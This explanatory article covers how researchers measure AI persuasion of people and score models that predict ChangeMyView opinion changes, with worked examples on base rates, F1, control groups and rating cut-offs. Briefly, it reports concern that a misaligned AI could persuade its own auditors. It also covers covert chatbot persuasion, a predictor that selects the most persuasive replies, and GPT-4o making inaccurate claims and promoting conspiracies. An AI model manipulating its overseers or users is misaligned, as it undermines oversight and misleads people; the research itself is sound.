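# Measuring opinion change by language models, and how rare view changes affect F1 scores

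## Two different measurements: moving beliefs and predicting that they will move

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or support. The systems used are mostly large language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of it and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers in this area measure both how far a model's messages move people's opinions and how well a model can predict whether a given message will move a given person. Both measurements concern a view change, meaning a shift in what a person believes or supports, but they use different data and different scores, and a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

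### An experiment on people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran experiments of the first kind with paid online participants. Each participant rates their agreement with a stance on UK policy from 0 to 100. A web application then randomly assigns them a partner for a text conversation. In the persuasion groups, the partner is an AI or a person who tries to persuade the participant to agree with the stance. In the control group, the partner is a chatbot that discusses a neutral, non-political topic. Afterwards, the participant rates the same stance again. The effect is the difference in average final agreement between a persuasion group and the control group, in percentage points, adjusted for the first ratings. For example, if two groups started with the same average agreement, and final agreement averaged 58 after persuasive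 conversations and 50 after neutral ones (invented figures), the effect would be 8 points.

The 8-point change is a group average, so it would be the same if everyone moved by 8 points or if one person in ten moved by 80 and the rest didn't move. We also can't tell from it whose view the conversation changed, because some people give a different second rating whatever they have talked about.

### A prediction about one person and one message

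ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue them out of it. A poster who changes their mind because of a reply answers it with a delta, the Greek letter Δ. The deltas give researchers many arguments with known outcomes, and *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses them for the second measurement. Its predictor is a language model that receives a post and one reply. The prompt instructs the model to play the post's author and answer with one word, "yes" if the reply would change its mind or "no" if not. In the full system, the predictor also receives a short profile of the poster, which another model writes from the poster's earlier Reddit activity. A "yes" is correct only if the reply earned a delta.

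In a study that tests whether a model can predict opinion change on Reddit, the posters made up their minds before the study began, and the people who persuaded them were other Reddit users. A paper can therefore belong to the literature on AI persuasion even if it doesn't involve an AI persuading anyone.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, gave models the task in two forms. In one, the model plays the poster and judges whether the reply has changed "its own" view. In the other, it is an outside observer and judges whether the poster's view would have changed. Both forms compare the model's answer with the human poster's delta, so both measure how well the answer matches a person's reaction, although the role-play can look like a test of whether the model itself is open to persuasion.

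Some predictors give a number instead of a yes or a no. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) truncate each discussion at a random point, ask a model to rate from 1 to 10 how likely the poster is to change their opinion, and convert the rating into a probability. Researchers turn such a number into a yes or a no by choosing a cut-off, here 0.5, and counting everything above it as "yes".

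### Persuader and predictor

"Model" can therefore mean either the persuader or the predictor. The persuader, which can also be a person, tries to change someone's view. The predictor judges whether a message will change, or has changed, someone's view. A claim such as "bigger models are better at persuasion" could mean that they change views more effectively or that they predict view changes more accurately, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

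One research project can include both a persuader and a predictor. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used chatbots as persuaders, having them argue with participants about British political issues. The team also trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict, from a conversation up to a given point, how far the participant's belief would change. The researchers call this predictor a reward model, a common term for a model that scores another model's outputs. In some conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, the predictor scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring reply.

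The participants' ratings afterwards measure how persuasive the combination was. Measuring directly how good the predictor was would require comparing its forecasts with the changes that participants reported. The two measurements can easily differ, because a predictor whose forecasts are all far too high can still help to choose replies if it tends to rank the better ones above the worse ones.

### Who wants which measurement, and why

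AI developers and governments measure persuaders because a system that reliably changes minds could do a lot of harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which lists the dangerous capabilities the company watches for, includes an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. Testing for this partly depends on measuring what people believe before and after they talk to the model, so Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, runs studies on people. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes nine of these studies, with over 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. King separates efficacy, which is whether the model changes minds and is therefore the persuader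 measurement, from propensity, which is how often the model tries manipulative tactics. Researchers can count propensity from transcripts without asking anyone what they believe.

Regulation gives developers another reason. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, providers always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise an AI safety concern in their 2026 paper, that a system with misaligned objectives could use persuasion on the people who audit it.

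Social scientists had reasons to measure persuasion before chatbots existed, because elections, fundraising drives and policy disputes depend on who persuades whom. Chatbots can now persuade people too, and they are also convenient for studying persuasion. A researcher can tell a chatbot to argue from facts in one conversation and from stories in the next, and compare the effects. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues did this with eight instructions, most of them drawn from theories of persuasion.

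The first argument for predictors is that experiments require many people and a lot of time. The 2026 experiments had 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders, and ran from October 2025 to May 2026. A predictor needs no new participants once it exists, so a laboratory could use a good enough one in place of people to check every version of a model. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tried something similar for *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* in April 2024. People in that study rated a claim, read an argument for it and rated the claim again, and the company also tried to have models do the judging.

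Social scientists have a similar use in mind. Chen and colleagues note that researchers already use language models in place of human participants in simulated elections and online debates, and that these simulations can go wrong if the models respond to arguments differently from people. Freeborn and colleagues want to know which kinds of argument work. They test whether a model's forecast improves when they add information about a reply's rhetoric, such as whether it concedes a point or attacks an assumption. Park and colleagues name more practical applications, including health coaching, tutoring and targeted marketing, where a system would choose the draft message most likely to persuade a particular person.

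Safety evaluators also have reason to be wary of good predictors, because a predictor that picks the most persuasive draft makes the drafts' writer more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body behind the 2026 experiments, has a policy against sharing transcripts with third parties. Hackenburg and colleagues say they withheld all but a few examples because the transcripts often contain personal data and because conversations labelled with their persuasion outcomes could be used to train persuasive models.

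### The four outcomes of a yes-or-no prediction

A persuader's score is a difference between averages. A predictor's score is more complicated to calculate, because a yes-or-no prediction can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. For example, if 50 of 1,000 replies changed the poster's view, a predictor might correctly flag 20 of those 50 and wrongly flag 95 of the other 950.

| | View changed | View did not change | Total |
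|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction "yes" | 20 (true positives) | 95 (false positives) | 115 |
| Prediction "no" | 30 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 885 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

These figures are invented, but the proportion of view changes is realistic. In Park and colleagues' training data, the average post has 1.77 replies with a delta and 33.06 without, so about 5.1% of replies have a delta. In their test data, the averages are 2.54 and 35.30, which gives about 6.7%.

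This proportion is the base rate, the share of cases in a data set that are positive, which here means that the view changed. It depends on both how researchers assemble the data and how persuadable people are. Park and colleagues kept only posts with at least one reply that had earned a delta and at least one that had not, so the base rate on the forum as a whole is presumably lower still. Chen and colleagues paired every successful reply with an unsuccessful one from the same discussion, which fixes the base rate at 50%.

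Four measures can be calculated from the table. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that were right (20 plus 855 out of 1,000, or 87.5%). Precision is the share of predicted view changes that were real (20 of 115, or about 17%). Recall, which some papers call the true positive rate, is the share of real view changes that the predictor found (20 of 50, or 40%). The false positive rate is the share of unsuccessful replies that the predictor wrongly predicted would succeed (95 of 950, or 10%).

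Recall and the false positive rate together show which way a predictor errs. A high false positive rate means over-acceptance of ineffective arguments, as Chen and colleagues put it, and low recall means the predictor systematically rejects arguments that did persuade people.

Precision is only 17%, despite a false positive rate of 10%, because there are 19 unsuccessful replies for every successful one. A tenth of the unsuccessful replies (95) are false positives and two fifths of the successful ones (20) are true positives, so false positives outnumber true positives by almost five to one.

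A predictor that answers "no" every time would be right about all 950 unsuccessful replies and wrong about the 50 successful ones. Its accuracy would be 95%, well above the 87.5% in the table, but its recall would be zero, so it would be useless for finding persuasive messages.

A predictor is more accurate than always answering "no" only if its precision is above 50%, because each correct "yes" adds one right answer and each mistaken "yes" takes one away. With a base rate of 5%, that precision is very hard to reach, and a predictor that falls short of it can still be useful. Picking 115 of the 1,000 replies at random would turn up about 6 view changes on average, while the 115 that the predictor flagged contain 20. An evaluator with time to read only 115 replies should therefore prefer the predictor's selection, even though its accuracy is 7.5 points lower than that of always answering "no".

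Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally, which few users would do. A campaign that pays to send each flagged message wastes money on the 95 false positives, while an evaluator looking for dangerously persuasive messages would probably care more about the 30 that were missed.

Park and colleagues evaluate their predictors with F1 because so few of the comments in their data earned a delta. They also report AUC, the area under the ROC curve. F1 combines precision and recall at one cut-off into a single number, which is low whenever either is low. AUC measures how well a predictor ranks the replies that changed a view above those that did not, without fixing a cut-off.

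## How experiments measure whether a model moved people

Researchers can check predictions one by one, but they can't measure a model's persuasive effect on one person, because they can't observe what that person would have thought without the conversation. Persuasion experiments therefore compare groups of people, and most of their design is meant to make the groups alike in everything except the persuasion.

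### The steps of an experiment

Researchers first choose the issues, and the choice affects the result. Anthropic's 2024 study used 28 topics on which few people have settled views, such as content moderation and ethical rules for space exploration, because the company expected opinions on them to change more easily. Hackenburg and colleagues used 707 political stances in their 2025 study but only ten in their 2026 experiments, where elite debaters voted for the stances they expected to argue best. An average over 707 stances is better evidence about political persuasion in general, but a short list gives human persuaders time to prepare.

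Participants then rate their agreement for the first time. Anthropic used a single question with answers from 1 to 7, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) used a five-point scale. The 2026 experiments averaged the answers to three questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100. An average is steadier because a slip or misreading on one question counts for less.

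A computer then randomly assigns each participant to a group, so the groups differ only by chance in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else that could affect the second rating. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI.

An experiment can try to persuade people with one message or a whole conversation. Anthropic's participants read a single argument of about 250 words. In the 2025 study, some participants read a 200-word message and others talked to the same model for 2 to 10 turns. GPT-4o's message moved people by 6.1 points on the 100-point scale, and its conversations moved them by 2.9 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved people by 6.9 points, and its conversations moved them by 3.6 points more. An experiment that uses a single message can therefore measure an effect about a third smaller than one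 that uses conversations with the same model.

After the persuasion, or the control group's neutral activity, everyone answers the original question again, usually within minutes. In simplified form, the statistical model that Hackenburg and colleagues used to estimate the effect in their 2026 policy experiments is:

final rating = constant + b × first rating + issue + group + c × earlier conversations + persuader + participant + error

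The group term estimates the persuasive effect, holding the issue and the first rating constant. The statistical model also includes terms for the persuader and the participant, because one debater held many conversations and many participants took part several times (4,055 people account for 16,088 policy conversations). Conversations with the same person tend to be similar, so treating them as unrelated would make the estimate look more certain than it is.

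### What the control group and the first rating each remove

Without a control group, researchers would attribute every difference between the two ratings to the conversation. Some of the difference can be drift. A news story may break between the ratings, or people may become more moderate just from answering the same question twice. Drift affects both groups equally on average, so subtracting one group's average from the other's removes it.

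The control group also lets researchers subtract the effect of regression to the mean, which is the tendency of extreme ratings to be less extreme the second time. Suppose, using invented figures, that researchers invite only people who rate a policy below 30, and their first ratings average 20. Some of them would usually rate it that low, while others would usually answer 35 but picked a lower number that day. The control group, which answers again without any persuasion, might then average 25. If the group that has a persuasive conversation averages 34, its average has risen by 14 points, but only 9 of them are due to the conversation.

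This matters whenever researchers select people by their first rating, as Chen, Kalla and Le did in their second experiment, where the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view. Experiments on belief in conspiracy theories have the same problem, and *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) includes a separate check for it. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of participants who at first opposed the stance supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders. The comparison between AI and humans is fair, but the 48% includes people who would have crossed the midpoint anyway.

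The first ratings make the estimate more precise. With random assignment, the second ratings alone give an unbiased estimate, but it is noisy because people's opinions differ from each other far more than one conversation is likely to change them. Adjusting for first ratings removes most of those differences. If r is the correlation between first and second ratings, the adjustment multiplies the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) by √(1 − r²).

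For example, an experiment might have two groups of 1,000 people, ratings with a standard deviation of 30 points, and a correlation of 0.8 between first and second ratings. Without the first ratings, the standard error is 1.3 points and the 95% confidence interval extends 2.6 points on either side of the estimate. With the first ratings, the standard error falls to 0.8 points and the interval extends 1.6 points on either side. Researchers using only second ratings would need almost three times as many participants to get the same precision.

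All this assumes that the control activity doesn't change opinions on the issue, which is hard to ensure. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) measured how voice conversations changed opinions on a scale from −5 ("not far enough") to 5 ("too far"). Compared with the control group, an AI arguing for "not far enough" moved people down by 0.96 points, and one arguing for "too far" moved them up by 0.38. An AI that pushed in neither direction still moved people down by 0.37. Subtraction suggests that if this non-directive conversation had been the control, the first effect would have shrunk to about 0.59 and the second would have doubled to about 0.75.

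In Anthropic's unusual control condition, participants read arguments against undisputed facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their ratings hardly changed. This is some evidence that people weren't answering carelessly or agreeing with whatever they had just read. But it is weak evidence about drift and regression to the mean, because people who are certain of a fact have little reason to answer differently the second time, whereas people are often unsure about the study's real topics.

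### Errors that random assignment leaves in place

A control group doesn't remove the effect of participants wanting to please the researchers, because people in the persuasion group can usually tell which way they are expected to move, while people chatting about a neutral topic can't. Anthropic acknowledged that some of its participants may have reported larger shifts to seem persuadable or to follow instructions properly.

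One result in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) suggests that participants' willingness to please isn't the main cause of the effects. Participants who read a card disclosing that the chatbot intended to persuade them moved 6.8 points less than those whose card disclosed only that it was an AI. If participants were mostly trying to please, stating the aim should have made that easier. However, the card may have made people defensive, which could hide some willingness to please.

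Drop-out is a problem when it differs between groups. If people who dislike a persuader's arguments leave before the second rating, the persuader will look better than it is. In the 2026 experiments, between 3.5% and 5.0% of matched participants left before giving the main outcome, and in the first two experiments fewer left the AI and control groups than the groups with human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues used Lee bounds to test how much this difference could affect the results. The method removes the surplus participants from the group with less drop-out and recalculates the difference in outcomes, once without those who had the highest outcomes and once without those who had the lowest. AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders even in the worst case.

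The ends of the scale also limit what an experiment can detect. Someone who starts at 95 can move up by only 5 points, however good the argument. In the 2025 study, the average effect across conditions was 9.4 points among all participants and 15.2 among those who initially disagreed. Two studies of the same persuader can therefore report quite different effects if more participants in one already agree with the position being argued. Anthropic also suggested that people may stay close to their first answer because they remember giving it, which would make measured effects too small.

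### Three units for one effect

Researchers report effects in units that are easy to confuse. The simplest is a difference in scale points, but one point is a much larger change on a seven-point scale than on a 100-point one. To compare studies, researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation of the ratings, which measures how spread out they are. For example, the disclosure card's effect of 6.8 points equals 0.25 standard deviations, so the ratings had a standard deviation of about 27 points.

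Percentage points properly describe a change in the share of people who support something. To calculate that share, researchers have to turn ratings into yes-or-no labels. Chen, Kalla and Le count any degree of support as 1 and opposition or indifference as 0, so an effect of 0.203 in their paper means that about 20 more people per 100 supported the policy. Hackenburg and colleagues also write "percentage points", but they mean points on the 0–100 agreement scale, so an effect of 10 in their papers could arise without anyone changing sides.

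The units have no fixed conversion rate. For example, if attitudes follow a bell curve and half of people start on each side of the line between opposition and support, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations would move about 14 people in 100 across it. The shift would move more people if many started just short of the line, and fewer if most held strong views.

### What makes a model persuasive

Anthropic's 2024 study is now mainly of historical interest. It had 3,832 participants and compared arguments by five Claude models with arguments by people who weren't professional persuaders. Among both compact and large models, each new generation was more persuasive than the last. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then the company's most capable model, were about as persuasive as the human ones, with no statistically significant difference. Most participants moved by one point or not at all. The generations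 differed in many ways besides size, so we can't tell from the trend whether size was the cause.

In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK. To better separate the effect of scale from that of later training, they gave open models of very different sizes the same additional training for conversation. Among these models, ten times as much computing power in the original training was associated with a 1.8-point larger effect on opinions. Across all models, the figure was 1.6 points.

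Post-training, the adjustments a company makes to a model after its original training, can change persuasiveness more than a large increase in computing power. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart. The later one, from March 2025, was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are thought to be much larger. The team estimated that a model with 100 times the computing power of the largest ones at the time would gain only 3.2 points.

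Choosing each reply with the predictor described earlier added 2.3 points for open models but only 0.6 for the companies' own models. Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Tailoring the arguments to the participant added just 0.4 points, surprisingly little given the public concern about targeted political messages. When the team combined the most effective choices, it estimated an effect of 15.9 points.

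Chen, Kalla and Le compared seven models with each other and with campaign advertisements. They ran two experiments in the US, in August and November 2025, with 19,145 participants in total. The two issues were whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. In the first experiment, talking to a chatbot raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points compared with a non-political video, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5.

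The comparison on the minimum wage is less reliable. A technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page, so the researchers estimated its effect from an earlier study, adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants. The estimate was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. On both issues the chatbot also argued at greater length, since the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds and the chatbot wrote 614 words in the median conversation.

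In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. These averages have standard errors of 3 to 5 points, because the effects varied a lot between issues and between arguing for and against. The minimum wage results are more precise, with standard errors of 1.4 points. On that issue, Claude led Grok by 6.0 points, about three times the standard error of the difference if the two estimates are treated as independent. Its lead over GPT-5 was only 2.2 points, which could easily be chance. The difference between the highest and lowest models is therefore much better established than the exact order of the ranking.

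### AI against expert humans

A chatbot that is more persuasive than a short video might still be less persuasive than a skilled person in conversation. In the first three of their four 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared models ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 with five groups of human persuaders. The selected laypeople were chosen through a tournament of 1,154 entrants. All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm, and half had held about 10,000 or more such conversations. In every group except the ordinary laypeople, the best performer could win £1,000.

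| Human persuaders | Number | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, they made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which was too small a gain to distinguish from chance.

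The AI did lose its lead when the team held it to human message length and speed. Debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per message, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under these limits, the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

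More facts may not always mean more persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le gave their models the instruction to use information that had worked best in the 2025 study and found no overall benefit. It helped Claude and Grok, but GPT-5's effect was 11.0 percentage points with the instruction and 20.4 without it. Within their conversations, explicit sources and numbers had almost no association with how far people moved. One team counted claims and the other had a model rate how prominent the evidence was, so the two results could both be right. The experiment with the slowed-down AI is the more direct test because the researchers assigned the change at random, but the change made messages shorter and slower as well as less informative.

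### How long the effect lasts

Nearly all of these figures come from ratings made straight after the persuasion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, found that nearly all experiments in the field measure opinion change this way and that follow-ups are rare. The 2025 study did follow up, and a month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original effect.

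In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants in their policy experiments again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. Of the 4,055 people, 2,782 rated their attitudes again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The team hadn't preregistered this follow-up, but people who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to a person.

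Hackenburg and colleagues argue that inattentive answers or a wish to please can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. This seems right for the 1.9 points that lasted. The other 11 points may all have been real changes of mind that faded, or some may have come from insincere answers, and the follow-up can't show which. Either way, an effect measured minutes after a conversation poorly predicts what people will think at an election six months later, unless the persuader talks to them again. Hackenburg and colleagues name repeated conversations as a question for future research.

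### Laboratory persuasion and everyday persuasion

All of these experiments paid their participants, most of whom had a conversation whose only purpose was to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second had the unmodified chatbot. The third had the unmodified chatbot and then a single, openly persuasive conversation.

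Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as far. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation. This conclusion is more convincing because Kalla also co-wrote the March 2026 paper, which had described persuasive models as a potential threat to democratic societies.

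The third group makes this a much better test than a comparison between separate studies. Its participants came from the same pool and moved about as far as people do in survey experiments, so unusually stubborn participants can't explain the small effect of stealth. Chance is also unlikely to explain it. A rough calculation, assuming three equal groups and no adjustment for first ratings, gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.12 standard deviations for the stealth effect. Even the upper end is a third of the effect of the open conversation, and adjustment would narrow the interval.

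It is less clear why stealth had so little effect. People may resist arguments that appear in the middle of another task, or they may rarely have raised the policy. If, for illustration, only one participant in ten had raised it and nobody else's views had changed, the effect on those who did would have been 0.34 standard deviations, about as large as that of the open conversation. Which explanation is right hardly matters for estimating how much an ordinary chatbot could sway a population on one policy, because the average already includes people who never discuss it, but it matters a great deal for a chatbot that steers conversations towards politics instead of waiting for users to bring it up.

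Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts the experimental effects but thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving would be useful to a campaign, but it is much smaller than one might expect from software that can talk to millions of people at once.

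Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, arguing that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world. If every campaign and intelligence agency has access to a superhuman persuader, Tadepalli argues, we should be able to see its effects. This argument is weaker evidence than Kalla's experiment because real campaigns don't have control groups, and even a real shift of a point or two in public opinion would be very hard to trace to chatbots.

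Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of the sceptics' case. They write that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness, and that it is hard to get people to talk for 14 minutes without paying them. But they also point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and that campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. Their fourth experiment also measured donations, by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the team detected no effect of either on a new donation.

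The laboratory figures deserve more weight when the situation of interest resembles the laboratory. For a voter who uses a chatbot mostly for recipes and emails, Kalla's 0.034 is the better guide. The laboratory result may be closer for an employee whose job is to question an AI system about its own behaviour, because that person can't avoid a long conversation with it. However, nobody in these experiments was a trained auditor on guard against being persuaded.

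Longer experiments would help, but they have their own problems. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) compares randomised trials, which are best for establishing causes, with field studies, which are more realistic, and simulated users, which are easier to scale up. It also notes that studies of real users typically last only weeks and that people behave differently when they know someone is recording their conversations. Kalla's experiment combines random assignment with everyday use, but its eight weeks are short compared with the years many people will spend using these systems.

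### Whether the size of a shift is the right measure

Some critics object to the outcome being measured, since a rating made minutes after a conversation covers only a small part of what people mean by persuasion. For example, it may not predict behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their own earlier research, in which effects on attitudes and on actions could be uncorrelated, and conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. The donation experiment therefore used a different instruction, telling the AI to explain what a donation would achieve.

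A rating also doesn't show whether true or false claims caused a shift. In the 2025 study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was most persuasive when told to use information, but only 62% of its claims were accurate with that instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. Participants in the 2026 experiments could barely notice such errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

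*DeliberationBench* (2026) addresses part of this problem by using deliberative polls as the comparison. In these polls, a sample of citizens answer questions about policy proposals, discuss them with each other and with experts, and then answer again. Participants in the experiment discuss the same proposals with a chatbot, and the researchers test whether their attitudes change in the same way as the citizens' did. As a control, a quarter of participants talk to the chatbot about travel instead. This is especially important because half of the twelve topics concern how people interact with AI chatbots, so using one could change someone's view even if the conversation never touched on the issue.

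Suppose that deliberation raised support for one proposal by 10 points and lowered support for another by 5. A chatbot that produced the same two changes would match deliberation closely. A second chatbot that raised support for the first proposal by 5 points and lowered support for the other by 10 would match it less well, even though it moved people in the same directions and just as far in total. The two chatbots would count as equally influential in an ordinary persuasion experiment.

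The benchmark assumes that deliberation is the right standard. Someone who thinks the briefing materials or the choice of experts swayed the citizens would see no merit in a chatbot that reproduced the result. The averages can also match even if people changed their minds for quite different reasons, including false ones. Researchers can apply the test only to proposals citizens have already deliberated on, which excludes most of the 707 stances in the 2025 study and probably most of the issues a campaign would choose.

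## Turning a change of mind into a yes-or-no label

Scoring a yes-or-no prediction requires a yes-or-no outcome, but opinion change is rarely all or nothing. Experiments measure it as movement on a rating scale, while on ChangeMyView, posters award deltas by their own standards. The researcher or the poster must therefore decide how much movement counts as a view change, and the base rate depends partly on that decision.

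### Cut-offs on rating scales

The simplest rule is to count a view as changed if the rating moved at least a set number of points in the persuader's direction. This cut-off applies to the person's ratings, not to the predictor's scores.

For example, suppose that the changes between first and second ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. They average zero in the control group, and the persuader adds 5 points to everyone's change in the persuasion group. Under these invented assumptions, the share of people with a "changed" label would be:

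| Cut-off (points) | Control group | Persuasion group | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 50% | 10 |
| 10 | 31% | 40% | 9 |
| 20 | 16% | 23% | 7 |
| 30 | 7% | 11% | 4 |
| 40 | 2% | 4% | 2 |

All five rows describe the same people and conversations. A cut-off of 5 points would give a base rate of 50% in the persuasion group, and a cut-off of 40 points would give 4%.

In the control group, which nobody tried to persuade, 31% of people still cross the 10-point line. People place a slider carelessly, read the question differently the second time, or happen to feel more strongly about the issue than they did ten minutes earlier. These fluctuations mostly cancel out in a group's average, but they inflate a count of people who moved up by 10 points, because the count leaves out the equally large number who moved down by 10.

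Changes can have a spread of 20 points even when participants are no more careless than usual. If both ratings have a standard deviation of s and their correlation is r, the changes have a standard deviation of s × √(2(1 − r)). With a standard deviation of 30 and a correlation of 0.8, as in the earlier example with 1,000 people per group, this is about 19 points.

The labels therefore contain less information about persuasion than they seem to. With the 10-point cut-off, 40 people in 100 in the persuasion group are labelled "changed", but 31 of them would have crossed it anyway. A predictor can't identify those 31 from the quality of the message, because the message made no difference to their label. A stricter cut-off helps only a little, since at 30 points, 7 of the 11 people labelled "changed" would still have crossed it without persuasion.

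A better questionnaire would help more. If it halved the spread to 10 points, the 10-point cut-off would label 16% of the control group and 31% of the persuasion group positive. The conversation would then account for about half of the positive labels instead of a quarter. The base rate would also fall from 40% to 31%, even though the persuader was just as effective.

Counting only people who cross the midpoint of the scale suits a referendum, where only the side matters, but under this rule a move from 48 to 52 counts as a change of view and a move from 5 to 45 doesn't.

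### Similar averages, different numbers of large changes

The cut-off can also decide which of two attempts at persuasion looks more successful. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued either for or against the theory, and the participant rated it again. The team included only people whose first rating was between 25 and 75, because firm believers and firm sceptics differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison.

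In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 points when the chatbot debunked it. The difference in size was not statistically significant, but 16% of the debunking group moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of the promoting group.

Judged by average shift, the chatbot looks about equally good at debunking and promotion. It looks more than twice as good at debunking if only shifts of 40 points or more count as view changes. A low cut-off might even make it look better at promotion, since small shifts were more common in that direction.

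Some of the gap at 40 points may come from the scale. First ratings averaged about 55, so people had more room to fall than to rise, and nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40. If first ratings followed a bell curve with the standard deviation of about 11 points that the published effect sizes imply, roughly a third of participants started above 60 and a tenth below 40. On that estimate, about 10% of those with room for a large change towards the theory made one, compared with 18% of those with room for a large change away from it. The gap is smaller but remains, and Costello and colleagues found it again in their fourth experiment with newer models.

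The researchers did not include a control group because, in earlier studies of this kind, people who talked to the AI about something unrelated hardly changed their belief. This is a good reason if the outcome is an average, but a weaker one if it is a count of large changes, where random changes don't cancel out. The comparison between promotion and debunking is safer because random changes should produce about as many large rises as large falls, apart from the difference in how much room beliefs had to rise or fall.

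Promotion and debunking did not have similar average effects in every experiment. When the team told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, promotion raised belief by 4.6 points, while debunking lowered it by 11.0. When told to promote conspiracies, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them, so belief fell by 14.0 points.

In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues also measured what people would post on social media. For the main results, they counted someone as willing to share a post if that person put the likelihood above 50 out of 100. Debunking lowered the share of people who would post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promotion raised it by at most 8.8 points with any of the four models, and none of the increases was statistically significant. They also analysed the original scores without the cut-off and reached the same conclusion. This check takes little work and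 would improve any study that turns ratings into labels.

### What a delta records

On ChangeMyView, posters label their own changes of mind by awarding a "delta" to a reply that changed their view. The forum's rules require them to explain their original view in at least 500 characters and to discuss it with the people who challenge it. With each delta, they must explain how and why their view changed, and a bot then confirms the award. Other users can award deltas too, but *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the forum as a test for predictors, counted only those from the original poster.

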